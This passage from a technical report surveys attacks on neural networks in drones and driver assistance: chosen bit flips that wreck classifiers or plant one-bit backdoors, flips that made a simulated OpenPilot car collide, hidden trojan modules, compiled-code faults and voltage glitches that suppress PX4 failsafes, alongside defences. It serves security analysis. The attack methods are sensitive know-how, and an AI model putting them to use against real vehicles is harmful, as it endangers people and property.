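If h is similar for the weights in a layer, a weight twice as large does four times the damage.

In convolutional networks, the method changes at most one weight in each kernel, a small grid of weights, because two changes can cancel out. A simple kernel for detecting horizontal edges has the weights 1, 2, 1 in its top row, zeros in the middle, and −1, −2, −1 in the bottom row. On a patch where every pixel is 1, its output is correctly 0. If the attacker changes the 2 to −2, the output becomes −4, which falsely indicates an edge. If the attacker also changes the −2 in the bottom row to 2, the output is 0 again.

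Galil and colleagues tested 48 image classifiers. After ten chosen bit flips, 43 of them had lost more than 60 percent of their original accuracy. Two flips reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8 percent. On many of the networks, even 100,000 random sign flips had no consistent effect. A single chosen flip also reduced one object detector's standard accuracy score from 0.38 to 0.01. After one flip, another detector missed a dog and instead reported a bird on the dog's tail.

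The calculation assumes floating-point weights, in which one bit holds the sign. In the 8-bit format, flipping the top bit moves every weight by 128 steps, and changing 100 to −100 takes five flips. Galil and colleagues also report strong results on 8-bit models, using a variant that runs the network once on random input. They report that one flip in ResNet-50 caused a 99.4 percent loss of accuracy. But their published algorithm replaces w with −w. If they did the same on the 8-bit models, the number of flips would usually be higher than reported.

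### A backdoor from a single flipped bit

A drone that receives random scores from its classifier fails at once, and its operator can see that something is wrong. An attacker who wants to stay hidden until a chosen moment needs a backdoor. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presented OneFlip, which creates a backdoor by flipping a single bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight.

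Flipping the highest exponent bit would ruin the network, and flipping a fraction bit would change the weight too little. OneFlip therefore looks for a positive weight whose exponent field starts with 0 and contains exactly one other 0, which it flips. For example, 0.08 equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁴, and its exponent field is 01111011. Flipping the second 0 gives 01111111, which represents 2⁰, so the weight becomes 1.28. Every weight of this kind ends up between 1 and 2 after the flip, which is large for most networks but not extreme.

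Li and colleagues choose the weight first and then compute a trigger to suit it. They adjust a pattern in the image until the neuron that feeds the weight gives an unusually large output, while a second term in the calculation keeps the pattern faint. Older methods chose the trigger first and then looked for bits that would make it work.

Suppose the altered weight connects such a neuron to the score for "path clear". The neuron outputs 0.1 on ordinary images and 10 on images with the trigger.

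| Image | Contribution to the score before the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 | 0.1 × 1.28 = 0.128 |
| with trigger | 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 | 10 × 1.28 = 12.8 |

The flip adds only 0.12 to the score of an ordinary image, which rarely changes the decision, but it adds 12 to the score of an image with the trigger, enough to exceed the score of almost any other category.

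In tests on four image datasets, including one of traffic signs, OneFlip's trigger worked 99.6 percent of the time on average. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points, or about six more errors per 10,000 images. No practical test flight would reveal a change that small. Unlike data poisoning, OneFlip does not alter the training data. It flips the bit in working memory, so the weights file and its hash do not change.

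The attacker must know the weights, have a few ordinary images, and run a program on the same machine as the network. As with the landing-pad trigger, a pattern that works on stored images may not work in front of a drone's camera.

OneFlip doesn't work on 8-bit integer weights because they have no exponent. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a counterpart, SOLEFLIP, which its developers present as the first one-bit backdoor attack on quantized models. Storing weights as short integers, as PULP-Dronet does, is therefore not a safe defence.

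### Two flipped bits in a simulated car

The nearest evidence on a moving vehicle comes from driver assistance. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues at Louisiana State University attacked OpenPilot, an open-source system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. Its network, Supercombo, combines camera, radar and GPS data to estimate the lane, the car ahead and the path to drive. Other software turns these estimates into commands. The team ran OpenPilot in the driving simulator CARLA.

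The search chose bits to cause a particular driving error rather than a general loss of accuracy. It ranked the weights by (g·w)², where w is the weight and g its gradient, and kept the top 100. It then tried individual flips in these weights on recorded drives and measured how far each one moved the predicted path. It kept the flip that moved the path furthest forward to cause acceleration, or furthest left to cause a left turn, and searched for a second flip in the same way. Most of the chosen bits were exponent or sign bits.

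The attack's acceleration flips took effect only when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead with little time to spare, and its steering flips took effect only when the car was driving fast near the edge of its lane.

Each simulation lasted up to a minute. The car started at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle, and then met a curve, a slowing car, a stopped car or a car cutting in. The team simulated each combination of situation and fault type 20 times, which makes 80 simulations per row of this table:

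| Intended effect of the two flips | Forward collisions | Side collisions | Average time to first hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 43.75% | 0% | 4.7 s |
| Steering left | 12.5% | 85% | 2.2 s |
| Steering right | 0% | 87.5% | 1.3 s |
| Acceleration and steering left | 41.25% | 57.5% | 7.0 s |
| Acceleration and steering right | 25% | 75% | 3.5 s |

Overall, 85.5 percent of the simulations with the chosen bit flips ended in a collision. There were no collisions with the unaltered network or after flipping two randomly chosen sign bits. Flipping two random sign bits among the 20 highest-ranked weights caused collisions in at most 3 percent of simulations. The attacker therefore has to test how individual flips affect the steering, in addition to ranking the weights.

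The timing rule contributed much less. Flipping the same bits at a random moment still gave a collision rate of 80.5 percent. But the team drew the random moments from a period when the car was already moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead, so the comparison probably understates the value of timing.

The attack also worked on a newer OpenPilot version with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. In two of the situations, bit flips chosen to cause acceleration led to forward collisions in 27.5 percent of simulations, but no side collisions.

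These figures measure the effect of two wrong bits once they are in place. The team changed the weights in software rather than attacking a real memory chip. The timing rule also requires an attacker to track the car's speed and distances and alter the weights within moments, which takes much more than the ability to cause a memory fault. The paper doesn't describe a driver taking over, although a driver would have little chance to react to a hazard that arises in 1.3 seconds.

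The result carries over only partly to the drones described earlier. Supercombo outputs distances and speeds with no fixed upper limit, so a wrong weight can change them by a large amount. The trail drone's scores lie between 0 and 1, and its steering rule limits turns to 20° per image, but even a small wrong turn can take it off the trail. The car's radar did not prevent the collisions because its data went into the same damaged network as the camera images, so it could not serve as an independent check.

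### What stands between these attacks and a drone

Rowhammer, the usual way to flip bits from software, works on DRAM, which most computers use as working memory. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row at regular intervals. *ROBBIN* (2026) explains that repeatedly accessing one row flips bits in a neighbouring row if the disturbance builds up faster than the refresh restores the charge.

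To flip bits in the weights, the attacker's program only has to access its own memory next to them. It needs no permission to write to the weights, and the attacker needs no physical access to the machine. *BitHydra* (2025) describes how a program that later loads the model can receive the altered copy from memory while the original file on disk remains intact.

However, the attacker can flip only certain bits. The memory cells that flip, and whether they change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, differ from chip to chip. The attacker has to find a cell that flips in the right direction and get the operating system to place the right part of the weights there. An attack with 13 chosen flips needs 13 such matches, which is why one-bit attacks like OneFlip matter. *ROBBIN* names these differences as a serious obstacle to a single backdoor that works on every device. To attack a whole fleet, an attacker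 would have to examine each drone's memory separately.

The need to run a program on the same machine is an even greater obstacle. Strangers routinely share computers in a data centre, but a drone's manufacturer and operator normally decide what runs on it, so the attacker must first get malicious software onto the companion computer. If that software has full control of the computer, the attacker can use it to overwrite the weights directly or send flight commands, and doesn't need Rowhammer. The method is mainly useful to an attacker whose program is confined, such as an add-on that processes photographs and has no access to navigation.

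Such a program might use bit flips to escape its confinement. *GPUThor* (2026) summarises four earlier Rowhammer attacks on graphics processors, three of which gave the attacker higher privileges. In one of these, GPUBreach, the attacker changed the tables that control access to memory and gained control of the whole system.

The earliest of the four targeted a model's weights. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6, a fast type of DRAM, and a drop in model accuracy of up to 80 percent. The researchers flipped bits in physical memory, but on an A6000, a workstation graphics card. The trail drone's Jetson TX1 uses LPDDR4, a low-power type of DRAM, so the result doesn't establish that the drone's weights are vulnerable.

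The smallest drones are less exposed to Rowhammer. A network that runs from a microcontroller's Flash and on-chip memory gives Rowhammer little to attack, because neither is DRAM. To change bits there, an attacker would have to rewrite the firmware or use physical fault injection, as with the hidden circuit board that Hsiao and colleagues assume. It would also be hard to hit one chosen weight with a voltage disturbance.

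There appears to be no published case of anyone flipping chosen bits in a real drone's stored weights during flight. The risk is more immediate for drones that get their steering commands from a neural network running elsewhere. If that network runs on a shared server, an attacker who rents space on the same machine may meet the usual conditions for Rowhammer without touching the drone.

Keeping the weights secret would make harmful bits harder to find, but it may not prevent an attack. Judging by its title, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes attacks that do not require knowing the weights.

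### Correcting, checking and hiding the bits

Error-correcting memory is the most direct defence. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5 percent more memory. It can correct one flipped bit in each 64-bit word and detect two. PULP-Dronet's weights would need only 40 kilobytes of extra memory. However, the memory hardware has to support error correction, and Rakin and colleagues note that small devices often lack such checks.

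An attacker can try to defeat the error correction by flipping several bits in the same word. Stronger codes correct more flips but need more check bits. In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) estimate that correcting t flips per word takes roughly t·log₂(n) check bits, where n is the length of the word including those bits. For 64 bits of data, that is about 7 check bits per flip, so correcting four flips takes about 28 check bits, or 44 percent more memory.

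Even the common type of error-correcting memory is a considerable obstacle. Zhao and colleagues chose to flip two bits partly because such memory can't correct a double error. But this is true only if both bits are in the same word, which the search they describe doesn't require. If the bits are in different words, the memory corrects both. According to *GPUThor*, error correction on graphics processors had been sufficient against earlier attacks, which produced only tens of flips in each bank of memory. *GPUThor* uses less regular access patterns to cause more flips, with the stated aim of attacking processors that have error correction.

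Protecting only the most important weights, for example by storing several copies of their sign bits, uses fewer resources. Galil and colleagues selected such weights with their own method, then used Rakin's search to flip up to ten bits. Without protection, ResNet-50 lost an average of 94 percent of its accuracy. Protecting 250 weights reduced the loss to 39 percent, and protecting 250,000, about 1 percent of the network, reduced it to 1.3 percent.

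The researchers write that protecting 1 percent stopped the attack on every model they tried, but in their own results MobileNet-V2 still lost 44 percent of its accuracy. This exception matters for drones because small onboard computers need compact networks, and Huang and colleagues used MobileNet-V2 in their simulated missions.

Changing how the program stores the weights may not protect them from bit flips. One proposed defence multiplies every weight by a constant c in memory and divides by c before use, which shrinks errors that add a fixed amount. But if a bit flip reverses the sign, c·w becomes −c·w, and dividing by c gives −w, the same result as without the defence.

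Obfuscation is meant to keep attackers from finding the right bits to flip. If it works, their chosen flips do little more damage than random ones, which most networks tolerate. *ObfusBFA* (2025) takes this approach and, according to its title, covers different types of bit-flip attack. This breadth is useful because attackers can flip bits in the program as well as in the weights. The attack in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, needed only one flip in running code, whatever the model. A related defense scrambles the memory layout, but Rahaman and colleagues argue that this only delays attackers, who can reconstruct the layout from side channels such as timing or power use.

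The range checks described in the previous section would catch some chosen flips but miss others. If all the weights in a layer lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a range check would flag a weight that OneFlip changed to 1.28, but it would miss a sign flip that turned 0.4 into −0.4.

Researchers disagree about whether training can make a network withstand chosen flips. Rakin and colleagues trained with one harmful flip per batch of images and found no benefit, because the network's 93 million bits always included other vulnerable ones. The FortiSky team reports success with a similar idea, but limits how many bits the attacker can flip.

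### Proving that a flip can't change the decision

Testing can cover only some of the possible flips. Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically that no flip of a certain kind can change the network's decision. Quantized networks are suited to this because flipping a bit changes a weight by a known, limited amount.

In the last layer of an 8-bit network with a step size of 0.0078 and inputs between 0 and 1, the worst single bit flip changes a weight by 128 steps, or about 1. Each of these weights affects only one category's score, so no single flip in that layer can change the answer if the correct category leads by more than about 1, though one might if the lead is 0.8.

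When the flipped bit is in an earlier layer, the verification program has to follow the possible error through all the later layers. It usually works with ranges of numbers, which widen from layer to layer, so it may fail to prove that a safe network is safe. The effort also grows quickly with the number of flips. PULP-Dronet's 2.6 million weight bits form more than three trillion pairs, so a program can't check each pair separately. A proof covers only the specified images and number of flips. It doesn't show that the network was right before any flips, or that the surrounding code is intact.

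### Watching the network for unusual numbers

BARE-AI, which Rahaman and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for the effects of flipped bits. Counters built into the AI chip record statistics about the activations in each layer, such as the share of values near zero. A small neural network compares these statistics with a profile of the undamaged model. If it raises an alarm, the system identifies the layers that deviate most and replaces extreme weights in each with that layer's average.

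The overhead doesn't depend on how many bits the attacker flips. The researchers estimate less than 3 percent more energy, less than 4 percent more chip area and about 10 percent more processing time. With 20 counters, the added processing time falls to about 6 percent and detection accuracy is still 93.6 percent. On image classifiers, the full system reached up to 98 percent detection accuracy.

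The system detected exponent flips with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, sign flips with 90 to 93 percent, and fraction flips, which usually do little damage, with only 70 to 75 percent. The reported attacks are designed to lower accuracy in general. A backdoor like OneFlip's barely affects ordinary images, so it would probably be harder to notice before the trigger appears.

False alarms would be a problem in flight. In a test with a single random flip, the false alarm rate was 4.2 percent. If that rate applied to every image, a drone processing 19 images per second would receive almost one false alarm per second. The drone could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but it would then respond later to a real attack. New surroundings also change the activations without any attack, and Rahaman and colleagues leave this effect to future work.

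The repair works better against some attacks than others. After 15 flips had reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent, the repair brought it back to 67.4 percent. After 100 sign flips chosen with Galil's method had reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on an easier task from 93 to 29 percent, the repair brought it back to only 47 percent. A likely reason is that the average weight is usually close to zero, so changing a weight's sign, for example from 0.4 to −0.4, barely changes its distance from the average. A filter strict enough to remove the altered weight would also remove many intact ones of the same size.

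The detection rates and the overhead figures also come from different detectors. The team measured detection in software on a large graphics processor, using a combination of three machine-learning methods, but calculated the overhead for a much smaller network designed to fit on the chip. The paper doesn't report how well the smaller network detects attacks. Even if it performs as well, a manufacturer would have to build the counters into a new chip, so BARE-AI can't protect drones already in use.

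## Attacks on the program around the weights

A drone can steer wrongly even if every weight in its network is correct. Reversing one sign in the trail drone's steering code caused this, although a reviewer who reads that code will find the change. Three recent studies describe attacks that also leave the original weights intact but are harder to spot. One attack adds a second network beside the first, another flips bits in the machine code that runs a network, and the third disturbs a processor while it is choosing an emergency action.

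### A second network beside the first

Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, simulated a wheeled robot that monitors stock in a shop. The robot regularly returns to a charging station, where it also corrects the errors that have built up in its estimate of its position. It steers by turning its two wheels, each with its own motor, at different speeds.

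A neural network sets these speeds. Its five inputs are the robot's two position coordinates, its heading, and the two coordinates of its goal. To train it, the team used a conventional formula to drive the robot to 200 random targets, and recorded about 100,000 situations with the wheel speeds that the formula computed for them. The network learned to imitate the formula, and its accumulated tracking error on the test path was only 5.5 percent higher than the formula's.

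The attacker adds a smaller network that receives the same five inputs and outputs a single number, m. The program then multiplies both wheel speeds by m:

ω′_left = m·ω_left  and  ω′_right = m·ω_right

If m is 1, nothing changes. If m is 0, the robot stops. If m is 10, wheel speeds of 2 and 3 radians per second become 20 and 30. The ratio between the wheel speeds stays the same, so at that moment the robot follows the same curve ten times as fast.

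The attacker trains the second network separately. In the training examples, m is 1 everywhere except in a 20 × 20 cm square around the charging station, where it has the value the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need the original training data and doesn't change the original weights. Younesi and colleagues assume that the attacker inserts the module after training, for instance through a tampered software update. The layer sizes in the paper imply that the controller has 100,098 parameters and the added module 4,609, so the module enlarges the model by less than 5 percent.

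In the first simulation, m dropped towards 0 inside the square, averaging about 0.1, and elsewhere differed from 1 by only about 0.01 on average. The robot stopped about 9 cm from the charging point, which an operator could easily mistake for an ordinary breakdown.

In the second simulation, m rose to 10 inside the square, and the module was less well hidden. Younesi and colleagues report an average deviation of 0.034 outside the square, but they divide the deviation by the range of m, which here is 9. The undivided average is 0.31, so the wheel speeds outside the square were wrong by about 31 percent on average. The error probably arose mainly near the edge of the square, where m was already rising, since m stayed close to 1 for most of the route. A tester who recorded wheel speeds near the station could have noticed it.

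The sudden acceleration was probably also milder than it sounds. The network imitates a formula that sets the forward speed to a fifth of the remaining distance per second. With 10 cm left, the speed is 2 cm/s, and a tenfold increase brings it to 20 cm/s. An attacker who wanted a violent collision would place the trigger area where the robot normally drives fast.

### Why the module is hard to find, and what would find it

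An attacker could get the same effect with one line of code that sets the speed to zero near the charging station. Younesi and colleagues argue that such a rule is easier to find because a reviewer can read what it does. The module looks like an ordinary auxiliary network, and a reviewer can't tell from its 4,609 numbers where it triggers or what effect it has. The argument is plausible, but the team did not test it by having reviewers or a scanning program look for the module. The team also points out that Neural Cleanse, the search for small patches described earlier, relies on a list of categories, which a controller with continuous outputs doesn't have.

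Even if an assessor cannot determine the module's purpose, they can find its connection to the controller, because the program has to multiply the controller's output by the module's. A structural comparison would reveal this multiplication. The assessor lists all the layers, inputs and connections in the delivered model and compares them with the approved design. The approved controller is a single chain of four layers, while the altered one has a second chain of three layers and a multiplication that joins the two. Hashing the complete model would also reveal the change, but hashing only the original weights would not.

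The comparison requires a trustworthy description of the design. If the attacker works for the supplier, the description might list the module as a speed limiter for docking. The assessor would then have to test what the module does, which is feasible for a network this small. On a floor of 4 × 4 metres, steps of 10 cm give about 1,600 positions. With 12 headings and 1,600 possible goals, that makes roughly 31 million inputs, and the module needs about 4,500 multiplications for each. An ordinary computer can test them all in minutes, and the trigger area would appear as a square where m isn't 1. A module that receives camera images couldn't be tested exhaustively, because there are far too many possible images.

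The idea carries over to drones, but the effect of m depends on which numbers it multiplies. Multiplying a quadcopter's motor speeds by zero would make it fall. Multiplying its velocity command by zero would make it hover, and if the attacker multiplied the command by ten, PX4 would cap the speed. On a drone that brakes based on a collision score, like the Crazyflie with PULP-Dronet, multiplying the score by zero would make the drone approach an obstacle at its full target speed, without changing any of PULP-Dronet's weights.

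The trigger is harder to transfer. Younesi and colleagues' module needs the vehicle's position, which GPS provides, but the trail drone flew without GPS. An attacker would need a different trigger there, such as a pattern in the camera image, and probably a larger module to recognise it. The module's size could also make it easier to detect on a microcontroller. The PX4 network of Hegre and colleagues has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, whereas Younesi and colleagues' module has two of 64, so the module could be larger than the network it manipulates.

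### Flipped bits in a compiled network

An attacker can also damage the instructions that run a model without changing its design. Developers usually train networks in a framework such as PyTorch, which reads a description of the network as it runs and calls a ready-made routine for each layer. For use on a particular device, they can instead compile the network into machine code, the instructions that a processor executes directly. The compiled program runs without the framework, which helps on small computers, and keeps its instructions and weights in separate areas of memory.

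Changing a single instruction can stop a program from using some of a network's weights. The neuron in the first section computes z = 0.75·x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + 0.1 and reports "path clear" if z exceeds 0.2. A program would normally compute this in a loop that multiplies each input by its weight in turn. If a flipped bit ends the loop after the first input, the program never uses the weight −0.5, although it is still in memory. For x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.8, the program then computes 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 instead of 0 and reports a clear path.

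Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, examined how many bits in such programs are dangerous. They compiled 16 versions of common networks with two widely used compilers and flipped the bits of the machine code one at a time. They counted a bit in an image classifier as vulnerable if flipping it reduced accuracy to the level of guessing without crashing the program. The programs contained about 16,600 vulnerable bits on average. The table shows three of the networks, all trained on the same ten-category set of photographs and each compiled in a floating-point and a quantized version.

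| Network | Version | Bits of machine code | Vulnerable bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | floating point | 311,808 | 8,091 (2.6%) |
| ResNet50 | quantized | 728,712 | 15,846 (2.2%) |
| GoogLeNet | floating point | 903,408 | 23,136 (2.6%) |
| GoogLeNet | quantized | 1,384,904 | 11,588 (0.8%) |
| DenseNet121 | floating point | 1,317,424 | 35,109 (2.7%) |
| DenseNet121 | quantized | 2,666,280 | 13,944 (0.5%) |

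Quantization limits how far one flipped bit can change a weight, but it does not protect instructions in this way. It also lengthens the program by adding steps that convert numbers between formats. The quantized ResNet50 therefore has nearly twice as many vulnerable bits as the floating-point version, although a smaller share of its bits are vulnerable.

The researchers traced some of the failures by hand in a small network. In one case, the program divided a layer's work among several threads, parts of a program that run in parallel. Each thread normally calculated where to store its share of the results, but the flip removed that calculation, so all the threads wrote to the same place. In another case, the program stored a row of numbers two bytes from the correct location. Each number takes four bytes, so the next instruction read half of one number together with half of its neighbour.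 A value of 0.69 became about 169 million, which dominated everything the later layers computed.

### An attack without knowledge of the weights

Many of these faults depend little on the weights, because they disrupt steps that every network of the same structure performs. About half of the vulnerable bits in a network trained on one dataset were also vulnerable after training on two others. Chen and colleagues call such shared bits "superbits".

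An attacker can prepare this attack without the victim's weights or training data. Knowing only the network's structure, the team trained ten networks on random noise with arbitrary labels, compiled them, and looked for bits that were vulnerable in all ten. About 70 percent of these bits were also vulnerable in the victim's program, compared with about 2 percent of randomly chosen bits. The search took an average of 41 hours per structure. Keeping the weights secret therefore offers little protection against this attack, and retraining the network may not help either, because the program runs the same instructions as long as the structure is unchanged.

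The team then used Rowhammer to attack physical memory on a server with an ordinary Intel processor and one DDR4 memory module. In a region of 256 megabytes, it found 17,366 flippable bits, or about one in 124,000. That is few for an attack that needs particular weight bits, but an attacker with thousands of superbits to choose from is much more likely to find one that matches a flippable memory cell.

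Chen and colleagues attacked nine compiled networks five times each. All the attacks reduced accuracy to about 10 percent, the level of random guessing, and none crashed the program. A single bit flip was enough in 71 percent of the attempts, and the average was 1.4. The earlier attacks on weights that the team lists for comparison needed 12 to 24 flips on average.

On a drone, this attack faces the obstacles to Rowhammer described in the previous section. The measurements cover x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, whereas the trail drone's Jetson computer has an ARM processor. The team's results for ARM are only provisional, but they suggest similar weaknesses.

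The attack also has no trigger, so the drone's behaviour changes at once. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a study by largely the same group, reports that about 80 percent of the vulnerable bits, when flipped, make a network give the same answer for most images. On a drone that sorts images into "obstacle ahead" and "path clear", a flip that fixes the answer at "obstacle ahead" would stop the drone, and one that fixes it at "path clear" could cause a collision. But an attacker may not find a bit for every answer. In one ResNet50 version, 8,543 of the 9,585 vulnerable bits led to the same category, and one of the ten categories had none.

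### Checking code that can disable the check

Protecting the weights doesn't help against these attacks because the weights never change. Their hash still matches, every weight lies within its normal range, and voting among three copies finds no disagreement. Chen and colleagues compared their attack with five published defences for weights and concluded, mostly by reasoning from how the defences work, that none would stop it. Error-correcting memory does help if it covers the instructions as well as the weights, although the researchers caution that it lowers the risk without removing it.

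The direct way to detect the change is to check the integrity of the executable (the compiled program) in memory rather than on disk. The program calculates a checksum, a short number derived from all its instructions, and compares it with the correct value.

The checksum comparison is vulnerable because its instructions are stored in the same memory as the network it checks. In an example from the BITSHIELD study, one flipped bit turns an ordinary instruction into two others that end the current routine immediately. If the checksum comparison comes later in that routine, it never runs, so the same flip damages the network and prevents the check from detecting the damage.

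BITSHIELD makes the check harder to skip. Before each layer, the program compares checksums and deliberately crashes if they differ. A second alarm, which doesn't use checksums, measures how strongly the last layer would have to change to turn the network's answer into a random guess. Before deployment, the developer records the range of this measure on the training images and widens it somewhat. During use, a value outside the range indicates a problem in the network's weights or code.

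To protect the second alarm, BITSHIELD scrambles some of the numbers it needs, using the correct checksum as the key. The scrambling operation, XOR, compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Applying it twice with the same key restores the original. For example, if the number is 5 (00000101) and the correct checksum is 54 (00110110), the program stores 51 (00110011). If the instructions are intact, the program calculates a checksum of 54 in flight and recovers the 5. If a flipped bit changes the checksum to 182 (10110110), the program instead gets 10000101, which is −123 as a signed number. With a number this wrong, the calculation will probably leave its normal range. Skipping the unscrambling doesn't help the attacker, because the scrambled numbers are just as wrong.

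In the team's tests, BITSHIELD stopped 97.5 percent of attacks on average, including attacks by someone who knew exactly how it worked, and increased running time by 2.5 percent. On a drone, an unfamiliar landscape might cause false alarms, because the normal range comes from the training images. The deliberate crash is also a problem, because a server can restart the program but a flying drone needs something else to take over. If the crashed program also sends PX4 its "proof of life" signal, the signal stops and PX4 starts an emergency action, but PX4 may not detect that the network has stopped if a separate program sends the signal.

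### A voltage drop at the moment of decision

PX4's emergency actions, called failsafes, run on the flight controller and contain no learned model. They can override commands that come from a classifier. For example, if the classifier sends the drone far from its operator, a failsafe can bring it home once the radio signal is lost. If an attacker suppresses the failsafe, a wrong classification can do more damage.

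Hsiao and colleagues studied whether a brief drop in the supply voltage can do this. In each clock cycle of a processor, electrical signals pass through chains of switches, and the result has to be ready before the next cycle begins. The switches slow down when the voltage falls. If a signal is late, the processor continues with a wrong value. It may misread an instruction and perform a meaningless operation, so that the program effectively skips a step. It may also read or store wrong data.

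In simplified form, an emergency routine could work like this:

1. Set the action to "none".
2. If the radio signal is lost, change the action to "return to launch".
3. Carry out the action.

If the processor skips the change in step 2, the action is still "none" in step 3, and the drone does not return. The program in memory is correct before and after the fault, so comparing its hash with the approved hash does not detect the fault.

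Wrong data can have a similar effect. PX4 represents its actions as numbers, including 0 for none, 5 for holding position, 6 for return to launch and 7 for landing. In binary, 6 is 0110 and 7 is 0111, so flipping a single bit turns a return into a landing. Setting the whole number to 0 turns either action into "none".

The team tested the failsafes for a lost remote-control signal, a critical battery level, and the lower emergency battery level. It first used a program that imitates the processor and inserts one fault at a time, such as a skipped instruction or a wrong bit in one of the processor's internal storage cells. For the emergency battery level, an attacker could exploit the outcome of 1,363 of the 26,976 simulated faults, or 5 percent. This percentage isn't a real attack's chance of success, because an attacker can choose a favourable moment but not exactly which fault the voltage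 drop causes.

The team also defined success broadly. For the lost radio signal, it counted a fault as successful if it changed any part of the routine's output, which includes the action, the recorded cause of the emergency and whether the operator may take over. Some successful faults therefore still left the drone returning home.

### From the development board to a drone

For the hardware test, Hsiao and colleagues used a development board with a microcontroller from the same family as those on many PX4 flight controllers. They removed the software layer that connects the failsafe routine to the rest of PX4 and disturbed the board's supply voltage with a laboratory device. The faults changed the result of all three failsafes. Most prominently, the routine chose no action at all. Other attempts produced invalid actions or made the processor restart. A restart would be dangerous in flight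 because the flight controller also keeps the drone stable.

The test shows that a voltage drop can change this code's decision on a real chip. But it was easier than an attack on a flying drone, because the program on the board signalled the laboratory device shortly before the decision. The hidden circuit board that Hsiao and colleagues assume in a real attack would have to detect the right moment without that signal, and with all of PX4 running.

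The team simulated a complete drone to find out how suppressing the failsafe would affect its flight. They changed the software so that the failsafe action became "none", rather than simulating the voltage drop itself.

| Situation | Intended action | Simulated drone with the choice set to "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-control signal lost | return to launch | held its position |
| Battery critical | return to launch | held its position |
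| Battery at emergency level | land | landed |

In the third situation, the drone landed anyway. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that PX4's landing logic has a higher priority than its return function. This result weakens their conclusion that an attacker can neutralise the drone's last line of defence. Losing the return function could still be serious in the other two situations, because a drone that hovers at the critical battery level will eventually reach the emergency level and land wherever it is, which might be on water or within the attacker's reach.

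The simulation may also overstate how long the effect lasts. Changing the software presumably affects the decision every time it runs, whereas a voltage drop affects it once. If PX4 repeats the check a moment later, it could still take the right action, and the attacker would have to disturb it each time.

None of the three failsafes checks whether a steering command is sensible. They respond to a lost signal or a weak battery, so they wouldn't stop a drone with a full battery and a good radio link from flying into a tree. The team also didn't test the failsafe that responds when a companion computer stops sending its "proof of life" signal. The drone would rely on that failsafe after a crash triggered by BITSHIELD.

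### Making the decision twice

Redundant decision code can detect a fault that leaves no trace in memory. The program makes the decision twice and compares the results. If one result is "none" and the other is "return to launch", the comparison shows that one is wrong but not which, so the program should repeat the decision or take the safer action. If a fault corrupts a decision 5 percent of the time and the two decisions fail independently, both fail in 0.25 percent of cases.

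But one voltage drop can affect both decisions. In the hardware test, the disturbance often lasted longer than the routine, so a second calculation immediately after the first could fail in the same way. A pause between the two would help, and a second processor with its own power supply would help more. Some flight controllers already have an additional processor for failsafe tasks, but if both processors share a power supply, the hidden circuit board could disturb both at once.

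Small changes to the code also make a skipped step less harmful. If the routine starts with "return to launch" and changes it to "none" only after confirming that the radio works, skipping the change causes an unnecessary return instead of preventing a needed one. If action codes differ in many bits, one flipped bit is unlikely to turn one valid action into another. For example, the 8-bit codes 01011010 for return and 10100101 for landing differ in every position. A program can also reject any code that isn't on its list.

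These measures don't rule out an attacker who causes several faults in succession. Hsiao and colleagues cite work by Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) on using multiple voltage faults to defeat protections against single faults. The attack requires a circuit board inside the housing, so inspecting the inside of a sample of delivered flight controllers is a useful additional check.

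## Using a copy of the weights to mislead an unaltered drone

An attacker who has a copy of a drone's weights can use it to calculate an image that makes the network produce a chosen output, then print the image and hold it in front of the camera. This can influence the drone's flight without changing anything on board, so every hash of the code and weights still matches the assessed version. The weights therefore have to be kept secret as well as protected from changes. Unlike the chessboard on the landing pad, the image doesn't need a backdoor in the network, and unlike the marks on the tanks, it doesn't alter the weights.

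### How an attacker calculates the image

The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image, much as Neural Cleanse does when it searches for a trigger. For each pixel, the attacker computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. The attacker then makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, according to its gradient, to move the output in the desired direction, and repeats the process many times.

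Suppose an image has 160 × 96 = 15,360 pixels, and a small change to any one of them shifts a score by 0.001. An attacker who knows which way to change every pixel can shift the score by about 15. An attacker who guesses typically shifts it by only 0.12, because the changes mostly cancel out.

An attacker on the ground can't edit the drone's images directly, so they usually use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that fills part of the camera's view. The patch has to work against different backgrounds and at different distances, so the attacker calculates it from many images at once.

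### A patch carried by a second drone

In *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues proposed mounting the patch on another drone, which can place it anywhere in the victim's view. They attacked PULP-Frontnet, a network for the Crazyflie whose weights are public. Like the person-following network of Cereda and colleagues, PULP-Frontnet is related to a classifier. It outputs four continuous numbers for a person's distance ahead, sideways position, height and orientation, so a false position leads the drone to the wrong place.

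The attacker chooses several false positions and looks for one patch that can produce them all, depending on where it appears in the image. The error to minimise is

L = average over all images C of Σₖ ‖p̄ₖ − f(place(C, P, Tₖ))‖

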